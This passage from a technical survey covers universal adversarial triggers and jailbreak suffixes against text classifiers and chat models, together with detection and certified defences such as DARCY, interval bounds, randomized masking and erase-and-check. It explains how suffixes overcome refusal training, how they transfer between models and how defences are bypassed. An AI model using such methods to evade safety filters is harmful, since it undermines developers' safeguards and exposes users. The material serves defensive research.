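To avoid triggers that reverse the meaning of a factual claim, Atanasova and colleagues added a second gradient term to the 2019 estimate. If e and o are a word's embeddings in the fact-checking model and in a second model that scores the similarity of two sentences, the search picks the word w that minimizes

$$(e_w - e_\alpha)^{\top}\nabla_{e_\alpha} L + (o_w - o_\alpha)^{\top}\nabla_{o_\alpha} L'$$

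Here α is the current trigger word, L is the loss for the wrong label, and L′ is low when a claim with the trigger and the same claim without it get the highest similarity score. Atanasova and colleagues weighted L by 0.6 and L′ by 0.4, because with equal weights the search tended to keep its starting word.

The reported F1 score of 0.702 for supported claims under this attack is an average over the ten best triggers. One of them, "never", lowered F1 to 0.048 on its own, so the other nine must average about 0.77. "Never" is an invalid trigger because it reverses the meaning of most claims, yet the similarity model gave it 4.27 points, compared with 5.13 for unaltered claims. The model may rate a sentence and its negation as similar because they share nearly all their words. Without "never", the attack on supported claims would look even weaker.

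Atanasova and colleagues also had GPT-2 write new claims from a piece of evidence and five trigger words. On 156 of these claims, made with triggers from the combined search, the fact-checking model scored an F1 of 0.635, compared with 0.866 on the original claims. But when people labelled the new claims, the F1 between the intended and actual labels was only 0.607. Asking for fluent text did not solve the validity problem. These examples are also not additive attacks, because GPT-2 wrote the whole claim instead of adding words to an existing one.

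### Detecting triggers

A perplexity filter rejects a text if its perplexity under a language model is above a threshold. Random words usually have a high perplexity, so the filter should catch most of the 2019 triggers. It works less well on fluent triggers. On SNLI, Song and colleagues' triggers had a lower GPT-2 loss than the ordinary hypotheses, so a threshold strict enough to reject the triggers would also reject much of the normal text.

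A filter that averages the loss over the whole text can also miss a short trigger in a long input. Suppose the 200 tokens of a review have an average loss of 4 and a nonsensical three-token trigger has an average loss of 12. Together they average 4.12, which few thresholds would distinguish from 4. The filter would have to check short stretches of text separately, but then an unusual name or a typing error could cause a false alarm.

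Checking for a change of meaning doesn't stop triggers. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) used a sentence encoder to compare attacked reviews with their originals, and removed those whose similarity fell below the limit used for word-replacement attacks. Two-word triggers still lowered a classifier's accuracy to between 28% and 30%. In practice, a filter would also need the original text for this comparison, but it normally receives only the altered text.

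Le and colleagues' own defence, DARCY, sets a trap for the gradient search. For each label, the defender picks some words as trapdoors, such as "queen gambit" for positive reviews. The defender adds these words to copies of reviews with other labels, marks the copies as positive, and trains the classifier on the original data and the copies together:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta, D_{\text{train}}) + \gamma\, L(\theta, D_{\text{trap}})$$

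The weight γ controls how strongly the classifier learns the trapdoors. The defender plants the kind of association that SNLI's writers had created by accident with "nobody". An attacker who searches for a trigger will probably find the trapdoors or similar words, because they are an easy way to lower the loss. A second classifier learns to recognize texts containing these words from the output of the first classifier's last layer. A list of forbidden words wouldn't be enough, because the search may find a similar word instead of the trapdoor itself.

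In most of Le and colleagues' tests, DARCY caught up to 99% of the attacked texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of ordinary ones. The classifier's F1 score on ordinary text stayed within one point of its original value. A simpler defence that runs the trigger search several times and trains a detector on the results did about as well on three of four datasets but worse on SST. Le and colleagues suggest that models trained on SST have more weaknesses than a few searches can find. Trapdoors avoid this problem because the defender decides in advance which triggers will be easiest to find.

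DARCY works only if the attacker's search ends at a trapdoor. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a search that avoids trapdoors. It lowered the share of attacked texts that DARCY caught by at least 40.8 percentage points when DARCY protected a recurrent network and at least 90.6 points for a convolutional one. In the same experiments, DARCY flagged texts with replaced words about as often as unaltered texts, as expected, because attackers who replace words have no reason to choose the trapdoor words.

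### Do triggers carry over to other chat models?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker may try to overcome this training by adding a suffix found using another, freely available model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported suffixes that transferred between models. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) write in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* that the attack carried over to models from several families, including ChatGPT, Bard, Claude, PaLM and Llama. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested transfer among 13 open models and found it poor and inconsistent.

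They also found that resistance to triggers differed greatly between two kinds of safety training. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model to imitate good responses, including refusals. In preference optimization, the model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. The fine-tuned models refused a range of unsafe requests but were highly vulnerable to triggers, while the models trained on preferences were extremely hard to attack, even with triggers optimized directly on them.

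This explains part of the disagreement about transfer. If a model resists even triggers made for it, triggers made for other models can't be expected to work on it, so the measured transfer rate depends heavily on which models a study includes. The two studies also support different claims. Zou and colleagues showed that some suffixes work on other models, which is enough to make them dangerous. Meade and colleagues asked whether triggers transfer reliably, and the average rate can be low even if a few transfer strikingly well.

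In Wallace and colleagues' experiments on SQuAD, triggers usually transferred better when the search used two copies of a model instead of one. Subhash and colleagues mostly saw transfer between models that split text into tokens the same way, perhaps because the same string can become different tokens in another model.

Meade and colleagues also found that most triggers optimized on fine-tuned models worked on new unsafe requests from five domains, so these triggers were universal across inputs but not consistently across models. The difference between the two kinds of safety training is less certain, because models from different developers usually also differ in their data, size and amount of safety training, and comparing existing models can't fully separate these causes.

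### Transfer between classifiers

Triggers also transferred unevenly between classifiers. Song and colleagues tested their natural triggers on a second classifier, built on the pretrained transformer BERT. Triggers found on the LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones. Triggers found on BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41 and 25 points, respectively.

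Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, looked for a single suffix that would mislead small language models on five tasks at once. The models classify a text by assigning probabilities to possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". Instead of trying one token after another, the search starts with a mixture of all tokens at each position:

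$$\delta_k = \sum_{v} P_{k,v}\, e_v$$

Here P is the weight of token v at position k, and e is its embedding. The weights are continuous, so the search can adjust them by gradient steps. Adding Gumbel noise makes the weighted mixture of embeddings behave more like a choice among real tokens. At the end, the search takes the token with the largest weight at each position. The search excludes the answer words and corrects for a model's tendency to prefer one answer before seeing any text.

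The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding a four-token suffix found on Qwen2-1.5B. The search did not use the other two models.

| Task | Qwen2-1.5B | Phi-1.5 | TinyLlama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | −17.2 | −28.9 | −2.3 |
| Inference (RTE) | −5.5 | −14.1 | −9.4 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | −28.1 | −45.3 | −40.6 |
| Yes–no questions (BoolQ) | −16.4 | −0.8 | −14.1 |
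| Physical reasoning (PIQA) | −6.3 | −0.8 | −3.1 |

The transfer was strong on all three models only for paraphrases, although Soor and colleagues describe it as effective and consistent. Some of the losses were small because the model did no better than chance even without a suffix. TinyLlama started at 45% accuracy on the reviews, and Phi-1.5 at 48% on physical reasoning.

The large losses may also come from a simple effect, in which a suffix makes the model give the same answer to every text. This would explain why Phi-1.5 lost exactly the same number of points with suffixes of four, six and ten tokens on sentiment, inference and paraphrases. In 11 of the table's 15 cases, the corrected score for the right answer rose on average, which suggests that the suffix raised the scores of wrong answers by more.

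Four worked examples in the prompt eliminated Phi-1.5's loss on paraphrases. Soor and colleagues conclude that examples partly protect the models, but on Qwen2-1.5B the suffix did more damage with examples than without them on all five tasks. On sentiment, the loss grew from 17 points without examples to 30 with them.

They also report that their suffixes beat triggers from the 2019 method, which barely affected accuracy on most tasks. However, the version they describe uses the nearest-token search, which Wallace and colleagues had found slower. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* reports that on positive reviews this search lowered accuracy only to 0.68, while the standard 2019 search lowered it to 0.09. The comparison between suffixes and triggers therefore probably understates how well the older method can do.

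### A geometric explanation

Subhash and colleagues tried to explain why a meaningless phrase can make GPT-2 write racist text. They proposed that the trigger acts like a vector in the part of the model's embedding space where racist text lies. The model would then treat the phrase much like a meaningful racist prompt.

To test this, they used the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and Wallace and colleagues' trigger. They collected ten groups of sentences, including variants of the trigger, the racist text used to find it, other racist text, and harmless sentences on several topics. For each sentence, they averaged the 768-dimensional vectors from GPT-2's last layer over all tokens. They then applied UMAP to these averages, which represents them in fewer dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. On average, the triggers lay closest to the two groups of racist text, for a range of settings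 and with up to 250 dimensions.

Favourable sentences about the same ethnic groups were further from the trigger than the racist sentences were, which suggests that the trigger and the racist sentences are not close simply because they mention the same groups. Triggers for two conspiracy theories gave a less clear result. They were close to sentences both for and against the theories, and GPT-2 sometimes responded to them with text that opposed the theory. In these cases, the vectors seem to reflect the topic more than the opinion.

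It is also unclear how much the geometry explains. A language model uses its last layer to predict the next word, and the search selected the trigger because it makes racist words likely. Any prompt with this effect should have last-layer vectors somewhat like those of racist text, so the similarity may be a result of the attack's success rather than its cause. Subhash and colleagues warn that reducing the number of dimensions can give an incomplete picture.

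The researchers tested the trigger's parts more directly by changing it. They fed all 24 orders of its four words to OPT-350M, another language model on which the original trigger worked. Only six orders produced coherent racist text, and five of those ended with the name of the ethnic group. When they replaced that name with each of 100 random English words, only five of the replacements caused problematic output. As with the SQuAD triggers, the effect depended on word order as well as word choice.

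### Training a classifier on new triggers

Adversarial training takes less compute with universal triggers, because a trainer can add one trigger to the whole training set and repeat the search as the model changes. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* does this for a sentiment classifier on SST. After training the classifier on the original reviews, the trainer runs 100 rounds in about two hours. Each round consists of searching for new triggers, putting them in front of some or all of the training reviews, and training the classifier again. The table gives accuracy on ordinary reviews and on negative reviews with a trigger.

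| Data used for retraining | Ordinary reviews | Negative reviews with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No retraining | 0.825 | 0.030 |
| Original data, plus triggers on 60% of reviews | 0.787 | 0.329 |
| Original data, plus triggers on all reviews | 0.780 | 0.329 |
| Only reviews with triggers | 0.839 | 0.488 |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 0.12 to 0.48, but the detailed results start from 0.03. The best model still got about half of the attacked reviews wrong, which is no better than random guessing.

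That model was retrained only on reviews with a trigger at the front, and the test put its trigger there too. The model could therefore have learned to give less weight to the first three words, much as BiDAF learned to discount the last sentence. A test with the trigger at the end would help show whether it did. If the training triggers contained strong sentiment words like those in the paper's examples, the model may also have learned to ignore real opinions at the beginning of a review.

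### Short training suffixes, long attacks

Adversarial training for chat models aims to make them refuse harmful requests even when an adversarial suffix is added, while still answering ordinary requests. Longer suffixes tend to make stronger attacks, but finding them during training takes more time and memory. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that training suffixes can be much shorter than those used in attacks. They claim that to withstand suffixes of length M, a model only needs training suffixes of length proportional to √M.

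Their proof concerns a far simpler system, a transformer with one layer and purely linear attention that solves regression problems. Each prompt contains N example pairs (x, y), where y = w·x for a random w that changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to predict y for a new x. The attacker adds M further pairs after the examples and may move each of their x vectors by up to ε. If R is the average error under the worst such attack and d is the number of coordinates in x, then

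$$R \le O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths. It stays the same if the attack suffix becomes four times as long and the training suffix twice as long. For example, a model trained on 10 added pairs and attacked with 30 gives the same value as one trained on 20 and attacked with 120, because 30/10² and 120/20² are both 0.3.

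The fourth power arises because training shrinks the model's weights. The damage from an attack grows roughly with the square of its length. Training on such attacks shrinks the weights in about the same proportion, so the model reacts less to the added pairs. The squared error depends on the square of the weights, so the training length enters to the fourth power and the attack length only to the second.

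Smaller weights also make the model react less to the honest examples, and the bound is too loose to show that the trained model predicts well. Before simplification, the bound contains the term 2Tr(Λ), where Tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances of x's coordinates. A system that answered 0 to every question would have an average error of ½Tr(Λ) under any attack, which is at most a quarter of what the bound allows. The theorem therefore describes only how the guaranteed error grows with the length of the attack.

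The proof also needs strong assumptions. Training must start from specially chosen weights, continue indefinitely, and minimize an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. The suffixes can't be much longer than the original examples, and ε has to grow with √d. Fu and colleagues compare moving an x vector to replacing a padding token with a real one. But an attacker on a chat model chooses among discrete tokens and wants a particular harmful answer, not just a large error.

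They therefore tested the idea on five chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They trained each model with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests. Training with 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in all experiments. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

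When the test used the same suffix search as the training, the success rate correlated with √M_test/M_train at more than 0.7 on every model. This supports the general pattern but doesn't show that the square root is needed. Many other formulas, including a plain ratio of the two lengths, also have success rising with longer attacks and falling with longer training suffixes, so they could give high correlations too.

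The results for four other suffix attacks were mixed. Two almost always failed after training, which left little variation to explain. For the other two, the correlation was clear on some models and absent on others. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.26 for one attack and zero for the other. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may not generalize well to new ones, a problem also seen in distractor training, and recommend training on several.

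Training also helped against two attacks that don't add an optimized suffix. One stopped working altogether on the two models tested. The other, in which a language model rewrites the request, fell from 84% to 42% success on Vicuna-7B after training with 20-token suffixes. Training with longer suffixes didn't lower the rate further, and with 50 tokens it was 55%. Training provides no guarantee, even for the suffix lengths it covers, whereas erase-and-check, a method from 2023, gives a proof for suffixes up to a fixed length.

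## 2019–2022: certificates for word substitution and why they do not cover added text

A certificate is a proof that no member of a stated perturbation set changes a model's output. Running the model on every member would prove this, but substitution sets are usually too large. Jia and colleagues instead used interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through the network and so covers every member of the set at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses the same method. Both papers deal with replaced words or characters.

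### A box around each word

At position i of a text P, the attacker may use any word in the list S(P, i). The defender takes the embeddings φ(w) of these words and finds the smallest and largest value of each coordinate j:

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(P,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(P,i)} \phi(w)_j$$

Together, these intervals form a box that contains every permitted word. Most layers of a network multiply their inputs by fixed weights a and add a constant b. If each input z_j lies between ℓ_j and u_j, the smallest possible result is

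$$\sum_{a_j>0} a_j\,\ell_j \;+\; \sum_{a_j<0} a_j\,u_j \;+\; b$$

Swapping ℓ and u gives the largest value. Jia and colleagues worked out similar rules for the other operations in LSTMs and attention layers. The defender applies these rules layer by layer to get a range for each class's score. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted substitution can change the predicted class.

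Take a classifier that averages the embeddings of a text and subtracts the second coordinate of the average from the first. It labels the text positive if the result is above zero. The attacker may replace two words of "This film is superb":

| Position | Permitted words | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | This (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | film (1, 1), movie (2, 2) | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
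| 3 | is (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | superb (6, 1), excellent (5, 2) | 5 to 6 | 1 to 2 |
| Average | | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 |

The original text scores 1.25. The lowest score the boxes allow is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is positive, so the classifier is provably correct on all four versions.

The lowest score of any real version is 0.75, so the bound is somewhat loose. "Film" and "movie" both add nothing to the score, because their two coordinates are equal. But their box also contains the point (1, 2), which isn't a word but would lower the score. In a deep network, each layer can loosen the bound further in this way.

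### Training for tight bounds

The bounds are too loose to be useful for ordinary models, so Jia and colleagues trained theirs to minimize a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst loss, which favors tight bounds. They also let the model learn to transform each word's embedding before they drew the boxes. Without this step, they could certify at most 52.2% of reviews in their development set.

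The table gives their results for a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews. The attack is a genetic algorithm that searches for a harmful combination of replacements.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With random substitutions added to the data | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| On the interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |

A model's true worst-case accuracy is at most its accuracy under attack and at least its certified accuracy. Training on the bounds brought these two figures within a point of each other but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

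A simpler defence would be to give all similar words the same embedding, so that replacing one with another has no effect. Jia and colleagues found that this would lose too much information. "Good" is similar to some words, which are similar to others, and this chain connects 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "excellent" and "terrible".

Huang and colleagues limited the attacker to δ replacements. Separate boxes would be wasteful here, because they allow every symbol in the text to change at once. Huang and colleagues instead started with the texts that differ from the original x by one replacement. They moved each of these texts, p, to a point δ times as far from the original:

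$$x + \delta\,(p - x)$$

The smallest convex shape that contains these points and x also contains every text with up to δ replacements. For a short text, this shape can be looser than the boxes. In the example, the boxes give a lowest score of 0.5, while this method with δ = 2 gives 1.25 + 2 × (0.75 − 1.25) = 0.25, as if the attacker could replace "superb" twice. The method is more useful for long texts in which only a few symbols may change.

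Huang and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers that read single characters, allowing up to three typing errors per sentence. A model with ordinary adversarial training had 74.9% accuracy against the HotFlip attack, but only 25.8% when they tried every permitted combination of errors, up to 1.4 million for one sentence. The model trained on their bounds had 73.1% accuracy on both tests.

### One free token

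Suppose the attacker now leaves "This film is superb" intact and adds one token at the end. The four original words are fixed, and their coordinates add up to 7 and 2. The new token can be anything in the vocabulary. If both coordinates range from −6 to 6 across the vocabulary, the lowest score the boxes allow is

$$\frac{7-6}{5} - \frac{2+6}{5} = -1.4$$

The certificate fails even though the attacker has changed none of the original words, whereas the attacker in the first example could change half of them.

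The added token also cuts each original word's weight in the average from a quarter to a fifth, so even a neutral token at (0, 0) lowers the score from 1.25 to 1. This can't change the label here, but it would if the classifier required a score of at least 1.1.

If the token can go anywhere, the words after it shift by one position. The second position might hold "film", "This" or the new token, and the other positions are also uncertain. A single set of boxes that covers every case must therefore span the whole vocabulary at all five positions. The lowest possible score is then −12, the same as for five unknown words.

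A classifier that only averages embeddings ignores word order, so the defender can avoid this last problem by treating the new token as if it were at the end. Convolutional networks and LSTMs depend on order, but the defender could compute a separate bound for each place where the token might go. A block of up to ten tokens in a 20-word text has 210 combinations of length and place, which is manageable, but scattered tokens have far too many arrangements. Even for a block, each bound has at least one position where the box spans the vocabulary.

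Huang and colleagues suggest that their method "could potentially be extended" to text added at the beginning or end. One way would be to reserve blank positions there and treat added words as substitutions for the blanks. This would keep the length fixed, but the attacker could still put any token in each position.

### Loose bounds and vulnerable models

A failed certificate does not show that an attack exists. In the example, the bound of −1.4 comes from an imaginary token at (−6, 6). Suppose the most extreme real tokens are at (−6, −2) and (2, 6). Each lowers the sum of the scores by 4, so adding either one gives

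$$\frac{5-4}{5} = 0.2$$

If no other token does more damage, the classifier is safe against every one-token addition, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

Now suppose the vocabulary also contains a token at (−5, 3). The box doesn't change, so the bound is still −1.4. But adding this token gives a score of (5 − 8)/5 = −0.6, so the classifier really is vulnerable. (If the token is a word like "dreadful", the new label may even be right.)

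For this simple classifier, the defender can tell the two cases apart by testing every token in the vocabulary. With longer additions and deeper networks, there are too many combinations to test. The lower and upper limits on accuracy then differ, as they do for Jia and colleagues' network trained on random substitutions. Its true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

The attacks of 2019 show that much of the difficulty in certifying models against added text comes from real vulnerabilities, not loose bounds. Wallace and colleagues' three-word trigger made a sentiment classifier mislabel most positive reviews as negative. No method can certify that classifier against the trigger on those reviews, however tight its bounds, so certifying them would require a different model.

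A model can still sometimes be certified when the box spans the vocabulary. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM on an artificial task, to predict whether the first and last words of a three- to ten-word sequence are the same. The attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After training on the interval bounds, the model was certifiably correct on all 1,000 test examples, so it had learned to retain the first word regardless of the words in between.

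This task is much easier than resisting added text, because the words the attacker controls never affect the correct answer. The twelfth word of a film review may be the critic's verdict in one review and the attacker's addition in another. A model that always ignored the twelfth word would be safe from additions there but would miss the verdict.

### Certificates from random masking

Interval bounds also work badly on large models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for the method on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the model's outputs. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and derives a certificate from the vote. *SAFER* did this for synonym replacement and could certify BERT.

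*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a list of synonyms. Its method makes copies of the text, replaces most words in each with a blank token, and has a classifier vote on the copies. The certificate allows an attacker to change any d words in any way, as long as the number of words stays the same.

Suppose a text has h words and each copy keeps k of them. Let p_c(x) be the share of copies of the original text x that the classifier puts in class c, and let x′ be the attacked text. Zeng and colleagues prove that

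$$p_c(x) - p_c(x') \le \beta\Delta, \qquad \Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of copies in which blanks cover all the changed words. These copies are identical for x and x′, so their votes can't change. β is the share of votes for c among the remaining copies of x. If p_c(x) − βΔ is above one half, c still wins the vote on x′.

For example, masking 90% of the words in a 40-word news article leaves four words in each copy. If the attacker changes five words, all the changes are masked in 57% of the copies, and Δ is 0.43. If 90% of the votes are for the correct class and β is also 0.9, the vote share stays above 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.43, or about 0.52, which is enough for a certificate.

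With 90% masking, Zeng and colleagues certified at least half of the articles in a news collection against any change of five words, with 91.1% accuracy on unaltered text. For short film-review sentences, the most they could certify for at least half was a change of two words, and accuracy on unaltered text fell from 92.4% with light masking to 83.3% with heavier masking. Sentiment often depends on one or two words, which heavy masking tends to hide.

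These medians may be slightly too high. Zeng and colleagues assumed that β equals the overall vote share, because the two were close when they chose the changed positions at random. But an attacker chooses positions deliberately. If the attacker replaces the word "superb", β is higher than average, because copies that keep that word are more likely than others to be classified as positive. The safe choice is β = 1, which lowers the number of certified words in the news example from five to four.

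The proof also fails if the attacker adds a word. Every copy of the attacked article then has 41 places instead of 40, so it can't be identical to any copy of the original. The share of matching copies falls from 57% to zero, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

A defender could pad every text to a fixed length, so that five words added at the end count as five replaced blanks. But one word added at the front would still move every later word and might count as dozens of replacements. Later certificates avoid this problem by removing words instead of masking them. *RobustMask* (2025) still uses masking, but for models that rank documents.

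### Rules that allow small additions

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) lets the defender describe the attacker's options as rules. Each rule specifies which parts of the text it matches, what can replace them, and how often the attacker may use it. One rule might duplicate any word up to twice, and another might delete words such as "the" or "and", so the rules can change the length of a text.

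Their training method, A3T, searches for the most damaging insertions and deletions, keeps the two worst texts it finds, and uses interval bounds to cover the permitted substitutions in each. The search may miss a worse insertion or deletion, so the training gives no certificate for either. To measure worst-case accuracy, Zhang and colleagues ran the model on every permitted version of each text. This can prove that the model is correct on a particular text, but it is practical only when the text has few permitted versions.

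For a sentiment classifier, they allowed up to two duplicated words and two synonyms. Worst-case accuracy was 47.9% with ordinary training, 56.0% with HotFlip training and 62.7% with A3T. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 82.4% to 79.0%. Duplicating words harmed the A3T model more than deleting function words did. Raising the limit from one to four lowered its worst-case accuracy by 11.4% for duplications and, in a similar test, by 1.1% for deletions.

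Such rules allow far fewer texts than a general additive set. A 20-word text has at most 211 versions with up to two duplicated words. If the attacker can instead insert any two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10^11 versions. The defender could write a rule that adds a known trigger, but a certificate for that rule would not cover a new trigger.

### Following the state of an LSTM

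A3T's interval bounds don't work on recurrent networks. In 2021, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published a certificate for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*. An LSTM's memory, called the state, is a list of numbers that stays the same length however many words the network reads. This suits rules that change the length of a text, because a certifier can follow the possible states without knowing the exact position of each word.

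Duplication gives a simple example of how this can work. Let H(i, m) be a box that contains every state the LSTM could be in after it has read the first i original words and m duplicates. There are two ways to get there. The LSTM may have read word x_i once, with m duplicates already used, or twice, with m − 1 used before it. If F is one reading step, the new box has to contain the results of both:

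$$H(i,m) \supseteq F\big(H(i-1,m),x_i\big)\;\cup\;F\big(F(H(i-1,m-1),x_i),x_i\big)$$

For a 20-word text with up to ten duplicates, this takes at most 231 boxes, while a complete check would cover up to 616,666 texts. If the model predicts the correct class for every state in the final boxes, the certificate covers all of these texts.

This saving reduces precision, because each merged box also contains states that no permitted text produces. The next reading step starts from this larger box, so the error can grow with every word. Even without insertions, Jia and colleagues certified only 63.0% of film reviews with an LSTM, compared with 74.2% for the convolutional network. *STR-Cert* (2024) found a similar problem in models that read text from images, where certificates for LSTM-based designs lost precision as the text got longer.

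Small rule sets limit this growth. The defender already knows a duplicated word, so reading it again may widen the box only a little. But if the attacker can insert any token, the certifier has to run the reading step on a box that spans the vocabulary. Unless the model has learned to ignore most insertions, the resulting box may contain states that lead to either label, and this uncertainty carries over to every later box.

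The method also depends on the LSTM carrying information from earlier words forward in one state. A transformer such as BERT has no such state, and one inserted word can change how it represents the whole text.

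## 2023–2026: certificates for added text based on deletion

Attacks that add words are easier to undo than attacks that replace them, because deleting the added words restores the original text exactly. Deleting "shot in Rome" from "The acting in this film shot in Rome is superb" brings back the original review. If the attacker instead changes the review to "The acting in this movie is excellent", deleting the new words leaves "The acting in this is", without the original "film" and "superb".

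Even without knowing which words the attacker added, a defender who tries every deletion up to some length will remove exactly those words in one of the attempts, and one who deletes words at random will do so with a known probability. Two methods from 2023, erase-and-check and RS-Del, use these facts to compute certificates. Both need only a classifier's outputs, not interval bounds.

### Erase-and-check

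Kumar and colleagues wanted to protect a filter that screens requests to a chat model. Against suffix attacks, their method erases the last token of a request, then the last two, and so on up to a maximum of d tokens. It passes the full request and every shortened version to the filter, and rejects the request if the filter labels any of them harmful.

Suppose the filter labels a request P harmful, and an attacker adds a suffix α of at most d tokens. The guarantee then takes three lines:

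1. Erase-and-check tries every number of tokens from 1 to d, including the length of α.
2. Erasing that many tokens from the end of P + α leaves P.
3. The filter labels P harmful, and one such label is enough to reject P + α.

The same argument works for an inserted block if the method erases every block of up to d tokens, and for scattered tokens if it erases every subset of up to d tokens. The argument holds regardless of how the attacker found the added text or whether it reads like English.

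Let h(P) be 1 if the filter labels P harmful and 0 otherwise, and let E(P) be the same for erase-and-check. Averaged over harmful requests, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[E(P+\alpha)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[h(P)\big] \quad\text{for every } |\alpha| \le d$$

The right-hand side is the filter's accuracy on harmful requests that nobody has attacked. Measuring the certificate therefore requires no attacks at all.

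Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. They prompted the chat model Llama 2 to classify each request, and it detected 92% of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. They also trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 400 harmful and 400 safe requests, and it detected all 120 harmful requests held back for testing. The certified detection rates are the same, 92% and 100%.

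The protection matters most for DistilBERT, because the filter alone is easy to fool. When Kumar and colleagues added 12-token suffixes found by gradient search, its detection rate fell from 100% to zero. With erase-and-check and a d of at least 12, no such suffix can make the system miss a request that the filter detects without the suffix.

The 100% figure is less certain than it looks. A filter that misses 2.5% of requests would still get 120 out of 120 right about one time in twenty. The harmful requests used for training and testing also came from the same collection, while ChatGPT wrote the safe ones, so DistilBERT may have learned to tell the two sources apart by style. The filter could miss a harmful request written in another style, even without any added text.

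### The number of checks

For a suffix, the method checks d shortened versions. For one inserted block, it checks on the order of nd versions, where n is the number of tokens in the text the filter receives, including any additions. For scattered tokens, it checks on the order of n^d. The table gives exact counts for d = 6.

| Type of addition | Versions of a 20-token text | Versions of a 200-token text |
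| --- | --- | --- |
| Suffix | 6 | 6 |
| One block anywhere | 105 | 1,185 |
| Scattered tokens | 60,459 | about 85 billion |

With DistilBERT as the filter, checking a safe request for two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds on one graphics processor. Checking for four took 4.59 seconds, and checking for six took 28.11. Checking for an inserted block of up to 30 tokens took only 0.30 seconds on average.

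Those safe requests averaged 14 tokens. A 14-token request has only 105 different blocks to erase, however large d is, which is why the time stopped rising when the maximum went from 20 tokens to 30. A long question with a pasted document would take far more checks. Protecting against several separate blocks also takes many more checks, because the number of versions grows roughly as (nd)^k for k blocks.

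More checks also give the filter more chances to reject a harmless request by mistake. Suppose it had a 0.1% chance of doing so on each version, independently of the others. A harmless 20-token request would then pass about 99% of the time with the suffix method, 90% with the block method, and practically never with the method for scattered tokens.

The real filters did much better than this because their mistakes on similar versions of a request aren't independent. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe requests and told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was too short or incomplete. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the method accepted 97% of safe requests with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. DistilBERT accepted 98.3% with blocks of up to 30 tokens and 99.2% with six scattered tokens. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster, and Kumar and colleagues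 stopped its tests at blocks of 12 tokens and three scattered tokens.

Some false alarms would remain even with a perfect filter. "Explain how not to commit fraud" is a harmless request, but erasing "not" turns it into a harmful one. Erase-and-check for inserted tokens has to reject both, because an attacker could have added "not" to the harmful request. The safe requests in the experiment were about subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie, and probably included few cases like this. The method may therefore accept a smaller share of harmless requests about crime prevention or computer security than it did in the experiment.

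### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers a harmful request only if the filter flags the original version. Llama 2 missed 8% of harmful requests with no added text, so the guarantee does not cover these. It also does not cover reworded requests or suffixes longer than d tokens. An attacker who knows d can write a longer suffix, and raising d increases both the computation required and the risk of false alarms.

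The guarantee also covers only harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues leave harmless ones unprotected on the grounds that few users would want to disguise them as harmful. This assumes that the user writes the whole input. If the model also reads web pages or emails, someone else could put a harmful sentence in them to block the user's request.

### Checking fewer versions

Kumar and colleagues also tested three faster methods that have no proven guarantee. The first, RandEC, checks a random sample of the shortened versions. When it checked 30% of them, it detected over 90% of requests with adversarial suffixes of up to 20 tokens in less than 0.03 seconds. A 30% sample will often miss the one version that matches the original request, so the filter must also have flagged many versions with a few tokens too many or too few.

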